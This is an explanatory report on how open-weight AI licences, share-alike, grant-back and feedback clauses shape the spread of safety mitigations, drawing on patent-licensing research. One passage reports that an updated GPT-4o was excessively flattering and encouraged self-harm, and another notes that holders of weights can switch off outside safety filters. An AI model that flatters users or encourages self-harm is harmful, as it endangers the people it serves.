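# How open-weight licences affect the spread of AI safety mitigations

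## What is an open-weight licence, and how can a safety mitigation spread?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. A developer who publishes weights normally attaches a licence, which sets out what others may do with the model and what conditions they must meet. Meta, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have published weights. Their licences range from a few paragraphs that require little beyond a copyright notice to long company-written agreements that list forbidden uses.

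Other developers then adapt these models, combine them and publish the results. Some of them build safety mitigations, which are measures meant to reduce harm from a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its answers. Others find out how the model fails. The licence partly determines whether that work reaches anyone else.

### Weights, derivatives and recall

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Developers with far less money can start from published weights, usually by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. For instance, a firm might fine-tune a general model on medical notes. The result is a derivative model, as is a merger of two models or a compressed copy of one.

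The limits of what counts as a derivative are less clear. Software licences rest on fairly settled ideas of what it means to modify or link code. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that a much broader range of things could count as derivatives of an AI model, including its outputs and a second model trained on those outputs (a process called distillation). Some licences claim these as derivatives and others do not.

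A developer also cannot recall model weights once they are published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main public repository for models. A repository can delete its copy, which stops many casual users from getting the model, but it cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded.

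Improvements face the same obstacle. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but, as Bengio and colleagues note, cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it. Such fixes are needed repeatedly because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the person doing it means no harm. A mitigation for an open-weight model therefore spreads only if many people separately decide to use it, and they must first find it and have permission to use it.

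### Four things that can spread

Modified weights carry the mitigation inside the model. A developer fine-tunes a model to refuse more reliably, then publishes either the full new weights or a small file of changes to apply to the old ones. Anyone who wants to build on this needs permission to run, alter and redistribute both the original and the changes, since the second developer cannot grant rights that the first withheld. They also need to know which version of the original the changes fit and how the developer trained them, but this information is often missing. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which proposes a safety patch for models after fine-tuning, describes organisations that must decide whether to deploy, block or patch a downloaded model under "incomplete supplier recipes".

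A safety classifier is a separate model that reads prompts and answers and flags the harmful ones. It can work alongside almost any other model, so a second developer needs a licence only for the classifier, not for the model it was first paired with. The terms of that licence can still be burdensome. Meta's classifier Llama Guard 3 comes under the *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement*, so anyone who ships it must keep Meta's notices and follow Meta's list of forbidden uses, just as they would with the chat model. The developer also needs to know which kinds of harm the classifier covers, in which languages, and how often it errs. Whatever the licence, Casper and colleagues observe that anyone who holds a model's weights can switch off an outside filter, so classifiers spread protection only among deployers who want it.

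Safety datasets contain, for example, dangerous requests paired with good refusals, or conversations that people have marked as safe or unsafe. A developer needs the right to copy the data and train on it, and perhaps to republish it. Several parties may hold rights in the same dataset. One may own the prompts, while another company's model wrote the answers under terms that restrict how others use its outputs. A licence to the weights does not settle these rights. Chae and colleagues note that standard open-source licences do not cover ownership of training data, so a developer who may freely use a safer model may have no right to use the examples that made it safer. To judge the data, the developer also needs to know who labelled it, what definition of harm they used, and which models supplied the text.

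Red-team findings are documented ways in which a model fails or can be misused, discovered by deliberate testing. Copyright protects the report but not the facts in it, so a second developer can generally act on a published finding without a licence. To do so, the developer needs to know the prompts, the model version, the settings and how often the attack worked. Permission matters earlier, because the tester must be free to attack the model and publish the results.

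Findings about a model's flaws are worth sharing because developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues add that malicious users may be able to study open weights to find flaws in similar closed models. A report that helps a defender can also help an attacker, which is one reason testers sometimes tell only the developer. In its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, Meta asks users to report violations, bugs and other problems, and directs them to a GitHub issue page where other developers can also read the reports.

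### Licence families

Classifications of AI licences differ. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) has a category of "machine learning licences" whose downstream obligations resemble those of share-alike software. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) instead groups Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma licences as "AI-restricted". Five families cover most of the licences a developer will meet.

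| Family | What the recipient may do | What the recipient owes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Use, modify and redistribute for any purpose | Keep the licence text and notices | MIT, Apache 2.0, OpenMDW 1.1 |
| Behavioural-use | The same, outside a list of forbidden uses | Obey the list and pass it on | OpenRAIL-M, BLOOM RAIL |
| Community | Whatever one company's own agreement allows | Often naming duties, a use policy, limits on very large users | Llama licences, Gemma terms |
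| Non-commercial | Use and share without commercial purpose | Stay out of commerce | CC BY-NC |
| Share-alike (copyleft) | Use, modify and redistribute | Offer distributed derivatives on the same terms | GPL, CC BY-SA |

The families overlap. CC BY-NC-SA is both non-commercial and share-alike, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, adds a use policy to a non-commercial licence. Behavioural-use licences began as an attempt to combine wide access with ethical limits. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) credits them with enabling the release of BLOOM, a large multilingual model, under terms that forbid uses such as surveillance and disinformation.

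OpenMDW 1.1, which the Linux Foundation published in May 2026, is the newest of the permissive licences. Ordinary open-source licences are copyright licences, but copyright may not protect model weights, because no human wrote them. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* explains that OpenMDW therefore grants patent, database and trade secret rights along with copyright, so that one licence file covers whatever the publisher shares. Recipients do not have to publish their modifications or contribute them back, but they lose their rights under the licence if they sue over the model for patent or copyright infringement.

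Governments have started to draw the same distinction. In a non-binding text on AI openness, the G7 digital ministers (2026) call a model "Open Weights AI" if it has an open-source licence and "Weights Available AI" if its licence restricts use by purpose, place or commercial scale. People usually call both "open-weight". TechTarget reports that Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk surveyed 68 models in May 2026, and that the 40 that were not closed split evenly between the two categories.

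### Licences and acceptable use policies

A licence grants permission. An acceptable use policy lists things users must not do, and it has legal force only if it is linked to that permission. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* links the two by requiring users to follow the policy, and a breach can end the licence.

Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models is only loosely tied to their licences. Most of the models carry Apache 2.0, while the policy is published on Alibaba's website and mentioned in neither the licence nor the model cards (the models' documentation pages). Apache 2.0 gives broad rights to use and modify the work and does not require the recipient to accept anything first. Chae and colleagues argue that this leaves no legal room for extra use limits, and they note that US courts have been sceptical of terms behind a link that the user had no reason to notice. Their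 argument seems right for a user who downloads a Qwen model and never visits the website. The policy may still shape behaviour by setting expectations, though that is weaker than a legal obligation.

Policies can also change after release. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) reserves the right to update its list of prohibited uses from time to time. Google could therefore forbid a newly discovered kind of misuse, but a developer who builds on Gemma cannot be certain which uses the list will forbid in a year.

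### Share-alike, grant-back and flow-down

Suppose developer A publishes a model. Developer B fine-tunes it on several thousand dangerous requests paired with refusals, and B's version refuses such requests more reliably. Developer C runs a homework helper on A's original model and wants to use B's work.

If A chose a permissive licence, B may publish the safer version, sell it or keep it to itself. C gets it if B publishes it, or if B sells it and C can pay.

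Under a share-alike term, if B distributes the safer version, it must offer it to recipients under A's licence. If C is one of them, C may use it, change it and pass it on. B can still keep the model in-house, because the duty begins with distribution. If B sells only to another firm, D, then C has no claim on B, though D is free to give C a copy. It is also uncertain whether B would have to release its refusal examples with the weights. The GPL, the best-known share-alike licence, requires the source code to be provided along with the finished program, but the open-source community has not agreed on what counts as the source of a trained model. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at Red Hat, told TechTarget that there are strong arguments for including training data.

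Under a grant-back, B gives A rights in the improvement. C receives nothing directly. A might include the improvement in its next release, where C would find it, or use it privately. Even A may gain little if the clause lets it use B's work but doesn't require B to provide the files.

A flow-down clause requires each recipient of a model to pass its restrictions on to the next. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* require anyone who distributes Gemma or a derivative to include Google's use restrictions as an enforceable provision in any agreement governing its use or distribution. If A's model were Gemma, B would have to bind C to those restrictions, and C would have to bind the next recipient. This would apply even if B kept the weights on its own servers and sold access, because Google counts a hosted service as distribution. These terms limit what C may do with B's work after getting it, but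 they don't give C a right to it.

### The starting point and the two hypotheses

Chae and colleagues provide the best available baseline. They examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026, and found that 85.0% state a licence and 61.4% use a permissive one, with 223 models under Apache 2.0. Only 21.2% carry an acceptable use policy. That figure excludes Qwen, whose models make up 19.2% of the sample, because its policy appears in neither the model cards nor the licences. Counting Qwen would roughly double the share, to about 40%, and would mean that nearly a third of the permissively licensed models have a use policy outside the licence.

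The count covers popular models, so it is weak evidence about the many obscure derivatives. It may also understate the share of permissive licences today. Meta, long the best-known user of a restrictive community licence, released its Muse Glimmer model under Apache 2.0 in August 2026 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Most popular open-weight models, then, have licences that require nothing of B towards A or C beyond notices.

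There are two hypotheses about what stronger licence terms would do. One is that they pool safety knowledge. Share-alike and grant-back terms could lead firms to share improvements they would otherwise keep to themselves, and flow-down clauses could keep restrictions attached to a model as it is passed on. If so, mitigations should spread more readily under such terms than under MIT or Apache 2.0. The other hypothesis is that stronger terms deter the work that produces safety knowledge. B may not bother to build a better safeguard if it must give it away, a tester may fear that breaking a model's refusals will breach the licence, and a company's lawyers may reject a model with unfamiliar terms. In that case, there should be less testing and fewer published mitigations under restrictive terms.

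The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) observes that proprietary developers frequently adopt risk mitigation practices from open-weight models, and that improvements in closed systems often inform open research. It does not attribute this exchange to licences. Comparing licence families will not by itself show whether licences affect it, because developers choose terms for other reasons, including the EU AI Act's lighter documentation duties for many models under free and open-source licences. Both hypotheses also assume that the terms reach the next developer. This is doubtful, because *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that most models with a permissive label lack even the text of the licence.

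## What do licences require developers to share or give back?

Even when a licence reaches the next developer intact, it rarely requires them to give anything back. Most clauses that appear to pool improvements only let someone use an improvement they already have. A developer with a better safeguard can usually keep it private without breaching the licence.

The wording of a sharing requirement matters because safety work takes several forms. A clause about derivatives may apply to a model fine-tuned to refuse dangerous requests, but it usually won't apply to a separate classifier, the examples used to fine-tune the model, or the test results that prompted the fine-tuning.

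### Grant-backs to the original developer

Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022) contains no grant-back, a clause that would require users to license their improvements to Meta. It lets people modify and distribute OPT-175B, a large language model released in 2022, for non-commercial research if they include the licence and an attribution notice. Meta had good reason to want improvements back, since it wrote in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* that it hoped wider access would help researchers design ways to detect and reduce harm. Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*, which covered the first LLaMA model, has nearly identical terms and no grant-back either.

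If developer B fine-tuned Meta's OPT-175B to refuse dangerous requests more reliably, B could keep the result or share it with other researchers, and Meta would get no special rights in it. But developer C could not use B's version in a commercial homework helper, because both Meta licences prohibit commercial use of derivatives and of data the model produced. For safety work, that ban was probably a bigger obstacle than the lack of a grant-back clause.

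Microsoft's research licence includes a grant-back. Users may modify source code and data for non-commercial research but may not pass the materials to anyone else. They may send their modifications to Microsoft, and if they do, Microsoft gets a permanent and irrevocable licence to use, sell or pass on the work "for any purpose". B could therefore give its safer version to Microsoft or keep it, but could not publish it. C would benefit only if Microsoft decided to release B's version.

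These terms let users share findings more freely. Users may publish results that include no substantial part of the materials, so a tester could describe an attack and report how often it worked.

The terms never mention model weights, so it is less clear how they apply to them. They let users modify source code and data, but only "use" object code, meaning a compiled program that a computer can run. *An “AI Model Component” Note for Open Source Licenses*, a proposal from the French consultancy inno3, treats weights as functionally equivalent to object code. On that view, B may not have had permission to fine-tune the model.

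Microsoft (2023) uploaded a research licence for phi-1.5, a small language model, in September 2023. The model's Hugging Face page later listed the MIT licence instead. Under the MIT licence, another developer could publish a safer version of the model, and Microsoft would have no special claim on it.

NVIDIA's non-commercial licence has a grant-back that applies whether or not B sends anything. The licence limits everyone else to research and evaluation but provides that NVIDIA "and its affiliates may use the Work and any derivative works commercially". NVIDIA (2024) attached the same clause to MambaVision, an image-recognition model.

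If B publishes a safer version of such a model, C can study it but cannot use it commercially, while NVIDIA can. B may write its own terms for the new version, but they must preserve this limit. NVIDIA gains nothing if B keeps the version private, because the licence does not require B to share weights, training examples or documentation. The licence also does not count anything that remains separable from the original as a derivative work. A classifier that B trained independently and placed in front of the model would therefore probably fall outside the grant-back.

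These terms give B a reason not to publish a good safeguard, since doing so would help NVIDIA commercially without helping B. Researchers have measured how grant-backs affect invention in patent licensing, but that evidence does not come from AI models.

Other licences let developers keep their improvements. Under Liquid AI's *LFM License*, users own their modifications, although the licence still governs how they use the resulting models. NVIDIA does not seek a grant-back for every model. Its separate open model licence lets developers set additional or different terms for their modifications (NVIDIA, 2024).

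### Feedback clauses

The feedback clause in xAI's Community License for Grok 2 (xAI, 2025) gives the company a permanent, irrevocable and royalty-free licence to use any "feedback, suggestions, or ideas" that users provide. A message describing a prompt that defeats the model's refusals would probably count as feedback. xAI could use it to improve the next model, but would not have to fix the problem, warn other Grok developers or pay the user who reported it.

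The tester does not have to tell xAI anything, and the feedback clause does not prevent them from publishing the finding elsewhere. The licence also makes users responsible for "appropriate safety measures, including filters and human oversight", but does not require them to share those measures. Ten companies deploying Grok 2 could therefore each build a filter for the same weakness without knowing about the others.

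Microsoft's research licence goes further than xAI's by letting the company use feedback without restriction, even if the sender has marked it confidential. This could help a finding spread, since Microsoft would be free to warn other developers. It could also discourage testers from reporting an attack they want kept secret until a fix is ready, because the licence gives no assurance that Microsoft would keep it secret.

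### Share-alike and hosted models

The GPL's share-alike duty applies only when someone distributes the program. Version 2, as reproduced by the software project ccbittorrent, does not restrict running it.

This leaves a large gap for AI, because many people use models without receiving a copy. They send prompts through a website, and the company runs the model on its own server and returns only the answers. If B fine-tunes a GPL model to refuse dangerous requests and offers it this way, B has distributed nothing and its customers have no right to the safer weights. They also have no right to the safeguards B puts around the model, such as a classifier that screens answers or a system that looks for accounts making repeated dangerous requests. B can use these safeguards for years without any other developer seeing them.

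Software developers faced this problem when programs moved onto the web. The AGPL, a variant of the GPL, addresses it by giving people who use a program over a network access to its code. The AGPL is more likely than the GPL to cover a safety fine-tune on a company's server, but only if the fine-tune's weights count as part of the licensed program. It may still not cover separate safeguards. inno3 applies the software distinction between a derivative work and programs that merely sit side by side, and treats a model as independent if a program calls it through a public API (a way to send requests to an outside service). On that reading, a company that bought its filtering from such a service would not have to disclose the filter.

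The Freedom of Development Project's *Fair AI Public License 1.0* defines modification to include training a model further or combining it with another model. Anyone who lets users interact with a modified model over a network must give those users a reasonable way to get the source code, which under this licence includes the model. If users interact only with the modified model, a link to download it is enough.

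If A had used this licence, B would have to offer its customers the safer weights, under terms that allow everything A's licence allows. C could become a customer and adapt the weights. B could still withhold the dangerous requests and the refusals it had trained on, because the licence excludes training datasets from source code. B also wouldn't have to share a version it used only internally, or a classifier it had built from an unrelated model.

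A developer could also weaken the duty by using the model under the AGPL, which the Fair AI licence allows as an alternative. The AGPL was written for software, before anyone was fine-tuning language models, and the developer could argue that its older definitions apply. Like any share-alike duty, this one is also of little use to C if the licence label disappears when someone re-uploads the model.

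### What counts as a derivative?

Share-alike conditions depend on copyright. *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning* (Szkalej and Senftleben, 2024) explains that someone who ignores the condition loses permission to copy and adapt the work, and so infringes copyright. The condition therefore has force only where a person does something that would otherwise need the copyright owner's permission.

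There is a fairly strong case that a fine-tune is a derivative, because it starts as a copy of the original weights. The case is much weaker if copyright does not protect weights at all. The licensor could then try to enforce the licence as a contract, but would have to show that the fine-tuner had agreed to it. Courts have not settled the matter, and inno3 reports that no court has ruled on the related question of whether a model trained on share-alike data is a derivative work of that data.

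A model trained on another model's outputs is harder to argue is a derivative, since it need not contain any of the original weights. Version 2 of the GPL covers a program's output only if the output is itself a work based on the program, which an ordinary chatbot answer probably is not. The Fair AI licence disclaims any rights in outputs. If C used B's safer model to generate 50,000 refusals and trained its own model on them, C would copy much of the useful behaviour and could probably keep the new model closed.

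CC BY-SA, a Creative Commons licence for text and data, requires anyone who shares "adapted material" to do so on the same terms. Szkalej and Senftleben find significant problems with applying that concept to trained models, curated datasets and AI outputs. EU law also has exceptions that let developers copy works for text and data mining without the owner's permission, though owners can opt out in some cases. If C trains on a CC BY-SA safety dataset under one of these exceptions, C does not need the licence and so has no share-alike duty. The duty is more likely to apply if C corrects the dataset's labels and publishes the new version.

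Szkalej and Senftleben suggest that the Creative Commons community could change this by reserving its rights and offering a new licence. Developers could train on the works, but would have to share the resulting models on the same terms. Releasing a safety dataset under that licence might lead developers to release more safe models openly. But it would also give companies with proprietary models a reason to avoid the dataset, which could leave their users worse protected. The licence therefore seems a poor choice for data meant to prevent harm, unless many developers are willing to open their models.

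Even where a share-alike duty clearly applies, B and C may disagree about what B must hand over. The inno3 proposal, revised in June 2026, tries to resolve this for copyleft software with a model built into it. The copyright holder would attach a note explaining what recipients need in order to change the model, including the weights, the training and evaluation code, the training settings, and either the data or a description good enough to assemble an equivalent dataset.

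For a safety fine-tune, this would provide much of the training recipe that developers often lack. C could see how B trained the refusals and repeat the process on a newer model. But the note is still a draft, and inno3 accepts that a judge might not adopt its reading. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, goes further and considers a machine learning application free only if its training data is free too.

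### The ImpACT licences

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, tried asking developers to describe their derivatives. In August 2023, Ai2 (2023) announced its ImpACT licences, with separate terms for models and datasets it judged low, medium or high risk. According to Ai2's summary, people could share a low-risk model or dataset and any derivatives they made from it. At medium risk they could share only the derivatives, and at high risk they could share neither. Anyone who released a derivative under the low-risk or medium-risk terms had to give Ai2 a Derivative Impact Report.

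Ai2's documents differ on what the report had to contain. *The AI2 ImpACT License Project*, by Dumas, Nam and colleagues, listed intended uses, energy consumption, data origin and funding sources. Ai2's summary described a form that took a few minutes and asked for basic information such as a name, an email address and the intended use. The clause in Ai2's *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024), the second version of the legal text, names only intended use. Developers could instead send Ai2 similar information in writing, without using the form.

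None of these descriptions covers known weaknesses, safety tests or mitigations. The duty would have applied to B's safer model, because the licence counts fine-tunes and models trained on synthetic data from the original as derivatives. B would have had to report before releasing the model, and Ai2 could have published the report. But B could have described a chat assistant for schools without explaining how it had trained the refusals or where they still failed. A public list of reports might still have helped C find out that B's model existed.

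The licence also protected people who reported honestly. A licensee who sued another party over information in that party's report would immediately lose the licence. Dumas and colleagues call this a safe harbour, but it did not deter lawsuits from people who had never accepted the licence, and it did not prevent Ai2 itself from suing. This protection could be more useful for reporting red-team findings than it was for reporting intended uses, because a developer who admits to a flaw has more reason to fear a lawsuit.

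It is unclear whether anyone filed a report. Ai2 said it planned to display reports on its website "in the future", but a search found no completed ones. Developers may have sent them privately or posted them in their own repositories, as Ai2 recommended. Ai2 would also have had trouble finding people who failed to report. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow et al., 2025) describes a lack of viable methods for tracing where a model came from. Without such methods, a licensor cannot easily tell which new models derive from its own.

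Ai2 soon moved its main releases to other licences. It had intended to use ImpACT first for its OLMo language models and their data. The Decoder reported that Ai2 released Dolma, the training dataset, as a medium-risk artefact and required researchers to give contact details. When the first OLMo models followed in February 2024, Interconnects noted that the models and code were under Apache 2.0 and only the dataset was under ImpACT. Two months later Ai2 moved Dolma to ODC-BY, a permissive licence for data.

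Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) cites feedback from researchers as a reason for moving the Dolma dataset to ODC-BY. The researchers had put Dolma to unexpected uses, such as predicting what data closed models had trained on. Ai2 (2024) wrote in its newsletter that ODC-BY would make working with Dolma "significantly easier".

A search found no similar explanation for the weights. Ai2 probably wanted to call OLMo open source. According to VentureBeat's *Truly open source LLM from AI2 to drive critical shift*, Ai2 promoted OLMo as "truly open-source" and as an alternative to restrictive models. The "open-source" label would have been hard to defend under ImpACT, which forbids a list of uses, because open-source principles let people run software for any purpose.

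Researchers' feedback led Ai2 to relax the terms on Dolma, which gives some support to the view that demanding terms deter useful work. It is weak evidence against impact reports in particular, because the medium-risk licence also restricted how people used Dolma and stopped them from redistributing it. Either restriction could have caused more trouble than filling in a short form.

### Does any licence compel developers to share findings or safeguards?

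No current major licence appears to require developers to share red-team findings, or to share a mitigation because it makes models safer. A search found no such duty in the full texts of the two early Meta licences, Microsoft's research licence, NVIDIA's non-commercial licence, the xAI Community License, the Fair AI licence and the low-risk ImpACT licence. Several of these licences are old or uncommon, and another company's agreement could contain such a duty.

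Permissive licences are popular, so a duty to share or give back is unlikely to be widespread. McDuff and colleagues examined 1.7 million model repositories on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Open-source licences accounted for 61.5% and licences with use restrictions for 12.1%. The open-source group includes MIT and Apache 2.0, which are permissive, but also some share-alike licences, chiefly the GPL.

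Copyright does not cover facts, so a developer that wanted to require testers to report flaws would need a separate contractual promise from them, like the one Ai2 obtained about intended uses. The developer would then have to identify testers who found flaws but did not report them, which is harder than noticing that someone has published a derivative model.

Developers have found it simpler to request reports of problems than to require them. Ai2's *Responsible use guidelines* ask users to report bugs, security concerns and violations, much as Meta does for Llama 4. A tester who finds a serious flaw and doesn't report it would therefore normally keep the right to use the model.

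## What have grant-back and share-alike terms done in other fields?

Open-weight licences require so little sharing that there is hardly any evidence from AI on the effects of a stronger duty. Patent licences have a longer record. Choi (1999), in *A Dynamic Analysis of Licensing*, cites a 1983 study by Caves and colleagues that found grant-backs in 43% of licensing agreements. There is little evidence on whether people make fewer improvements when they must share them, but most of it suggests that they do. In theory, though, a grant-back can also make the original owner more willing to share.

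### A worked example

Suppose developer B can build a safety mitigation for A's model at a cost of 10 (all numbers here are invented). The mitigation is worth 14 to B, because it wins customers who want a safer product, and 6 to each of B's five rivals (A, C, D, E and F). B loses an amount d in competitive advantage for each rival that gets it. Also assume that B must distribute the safer model to earn its 14, so a share-alike duty applies, and that every rival uses what it receives.

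| Rule | B's gain if it builds | A's gain | Combined gain of C, D, E and F | B stops building when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 4 | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Grant-back to A | 4 − d | 6 | 0 | d is above 4 |
| Share-alike | 4 − 5d | 6 | 24 | d is above 0.8 |

If the licence doesn't require sharing, B builds the mitigation and keeps it private. A grant-back helps A and slightly hurts B. Share-alike helps everyone except B, which loses d five times and so gives up building the mitigation much sooner.

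No rule is best at every value of d. When d is 0.5, share-alike produces a total gain of 31.5, compared with 9.5 under the grant-back and 4 with no duty. When d is 1, B would lose money by building under share-alike, so it doesn't build, and the grant-back produces the highest total gain, 9. When d is 5, B builds only if it has no duty to share. These thresholds depend on every rival harming B equally. If A were B's only serious competitor, nearly all the loss would come from A, and B would stop building at about the same value of d under either duty.

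B may also benefit when its rivals are safer. For instance, a scandal over one company's chatbot could frighten customers away from every company's chatbots, or lead to rules that bind the whole industry. If each safer rival is worth 2 to B, B stops building under a grant-back when d is above 6, and under share-alike when d is above 2.8.

B's willingness to share voluntarily has changed too, which limits the benefit of share-alike. If d is below 2, B gains by giving the mitigation away even without a duty to share. If d is above 2.8, the duty stops B from building it. Share-alike improves matters only when d is between 2 and 2.8. The width of that range, 0.8, is B's private profit of 4 divided by its five rivals. A larger benefit from rivals' safety moves the range upwards without widening it. A mitigation that is more profitable for its maker widens the range. If this one were worth 30 to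 B, the range would be 4 wide.

B might hope to get something in return, since its rivals would have to share their mitigations as well. That gives B a good reason to accept a share-alike licence but no reason to build mitigations, because it would receive its rivals' work whether or not it contributed its own.

### Why an owner might want a grant-back

In Choi's model of what a grant-back can achieve, published in its final form in 2002, the owner of a technology can give a licensee either of two versions. The peripheral version is what anyone could learn from the patent. The core version includes unwritten know-how, makes production cheaper and equips the licensee to invent the next generation of the product. A court cannot verify which version the licensee received, so the owner may take the fee and deliver the peripheral one.

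An owner's willingness to share its core technology with a licensee depends on how much it could lose by doing so. Suppose the next generation of the technology is worth V, and a licensee with the core technology has probability θ of developing it before the owner does. The owner then loses an average of θV by sharing the core technology. Royalties on the licensee's sales can make up for this loss, but they also raise the licensee's costs and reduce output. A grant-back lets the owner use the licensee's invention in the owner's own market, so the owner risks losing only the licensee's market. If V is 100, split equally between the two markets, and θ is 0.4, a grant-back reduces the owner's expected loss from 40 to 20. Owners will therefore share the core technology in more cases.

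The licensee, however, has less reason to invent under a grant-back. Without one, a successful licensee earns 50 from its own market and also captures the owner's market if the owner's research fails. If the owner has an even chance of success, the licensee will spend up to 75 on research, compared with at most 50 under a grant-back.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends partly on what the owner would otherwise have done. If the owner would have withheld the core technology, the grant-back increases the two firms' combined profit from research, because in this model a licensee with only the peripheral version cannot invent anything. If the owner would have shared the core technology anyway, the grant-back helps only by preventing duplicate research. In Choi's example, the cost of research is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and n times V, and the grant-back helps when n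 is below about 2.5. For harder projects, a second independent attempt is worth more than it costs.

Much safety research looks like a hard project of this kind. Developers do not know which method will withstand the next attack, so it is useful for several of them to try different ones. The calculation also counts only the profits of two firms and omits the loss to people whom a mitigation would have protected if the licensee had not given up.

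The benefit of a grant-back is less clear in open-weight AI, because a developer who publishes weights has already handed over much of its technology. Many developers still hold back their training data and methods, and a grant-back might make them more willing to release these. But Choi's model predicts grant-backs only where the licensee pays royalties. NVIDIA's non-commercial licence has a grant-back even though researchers can download the models it covers for free, so the clause probably serves some other purpose.

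Another theoretical paper, *Grantbacks, Territorial Restraints and the Type of Follow-On Innovation*, reaches different conclusions. It distinguishes improvements that need the original technology from "severable" ones that do not. For improvements that need the original, the owner grants licences with or without a grant-back, and the clause only makes the owner better off and the licensee worse off. For severable improvements, licensing happens only if there is no grant-back and trade barriers are high enough.

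A fine-tune needs the original model, while a classifier that screens answers usually does not. If this analysis holds for AI, A would do better to claim no rights in B's classifier. NVIDIA's licence happens to fit this advice, because it doesn't treat separable work as a derivative.

### What happened to licensees

The most direct evidence is *Licensing Fosters Rapid Innovation!* (Leone and Reichstein, 2012), which compared firms that had licensed a technology with matched firms that had not. Licensees invented faster, but a grant-back clause cancelled out this advantage. The clause did not have the same effect on licensees unfamiliar with the technology, although unfamiliarity itself reduced the advantage of having a licence.

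This supports the hypothesis that a duty to give back deters useful work, and it suggests that the duty would deter companies experienced in fine-tuning language models, which resemble the licensees the grant-back slowed down. A hospital adapting its first model is more like the licensees unfamiliar with the technology, but it is less likely to invent a better safeguard.

Another reason to doubt that the exception for unfamiliar licensees would apply to open weights is that the developer of an open-weight model usually doesn't know who has downloaded it. Laursen, Moreira and colleagues (2017), in *Evading the Boomerang Effect*, argue that a grant-back gives the owner a reason to help an inexperienced licensee develop the technology, since the owner will share in the results. A hospital unknown to the developer would accept the duty to give back without getting that help.

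Grant-backs are more common in some kinds of deals than others, so the slower invention that Leone and Reichstein found could partly reflect which technologies and firms end up with the clause. Laursen and colleagues examined 397 technologies licensed between 1984 and 2004, drawn from a database of biotechnology alliances. A deal was more likely to include a grant-back if the technology was close to the core of the licensor's patents, and less likely if it was close to the core of the licensee's. Leone and Reichstein matched licensees to similar non-licensees, but that doesn't fully remove the problem, because the non-licensees had no contract in which a grant-back could appear.

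In biotechnology, Laursen and colleagues expect a licensee with strong expertise in the technology to abandon a deal that includes a grant-back clause or insist on removing the clause. Someone building on an open-weight model normally can't negotiate its licence, but can choose another model. Most popular open-weight models have permissive licences, so a developer that introduced a grant-back might lose the people best able to improve its model, unless that model were clearly better than the alternatives.

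### Patent pools

In a patent pool, several owners combine their patents, use them as if they owned them jointly and license them to others as a package. A pool is closer to the idea of pooling safety knowledge than a grant-back is, because every member gains access.

The earliest American example is the Sewing Machine Combination, a patent pool that lasted from 1856 to 1877. According to Merges (2015), its patents gave three companies a dominant position in machines that sewed a lockstitch, which is stronger and less likely to unravel than the alternative chain stitch. *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?* (Lampe and Moser, 2009) found that patenting slowed once the pool formed, especially among its members, and recovered only after it dissolved. This contradicted economic theory, which predicted that the pool would encourage invention.

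Members of a pool may have less reason to patent what they invent, so fewer patents need not mean fewer inventions. Lampe and Moser therefore also measured how many stitches per minute the machines could sew, and progress on speed followed the same pattern. In a later paper, *Patent Pools and the Direction of Innovation* (2011), Lampe and Moser looked at patents and innovations by new firms and again found signs that the pool had discouraged work on the technology it covered.

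A single pool could have coincided with some other change in the industry. Lampe and Moser later studied 20 US industries during the New Deal era of the 1930s. The patent law blog Written Description (2012) reports that their August 2012 draft found a 16% decline in patenting in response to the creation of a pool. This makes coincidence a less convincing explanation, but the second study relies on patent counts, a weakness that the stitching data helped to overcome in the first study.

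Members of these pools could charge outsiders for the package, and outsiders may have avoided the technology for that reason. A share-alike licence would instead let anyone who received a safer model use it without paying A or B for further permission. The slowdown in invention among the sewing machine pool's own members is therefore more relevant to AI than the slowdown among outsiders. Those members had access to one another's patents, much as rivals under share-alike would have access to one another's mitigations.

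Even so, a fall in invention doesn't settle whether sharing is worthwhile. The pool studies measured new inventions, but a mitigation also does more good as more developers use it. In the worked example, with d at 0.5 and no benefit to B from its rivals' safety, developers who build 100 such mitigations and keep them private produce a total gain of 400. If a share-alike duty led them to build only 84, a drop of 16%, the total gain would be 2,646. A modest decline in new work would therefore not by itself show that share-alike harms safety, though the true drop could be much larger for AI, and rivals might not use what they receive.

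### Share-alike software

Share-alike terms have not prevented competing software companies from investing in the same project. Many of them contribute to Linux, the operating system kernel, under a share-alike licence, version 2 of the GPL. Competing companies also contribute heavily to Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Companies can therefore contribute heavily to a shared project whether or not its licence requires them to share their changes.

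Comparing the number of contributions to copyleft and permissive projects would not show the effect of the licence, because founders choose a licence with likely users and contributors in mind. Founders who expect companies to build products on their project may choose Apache 2.0 for that reason, and the project would probably have attracted more paid programmers under any licence.

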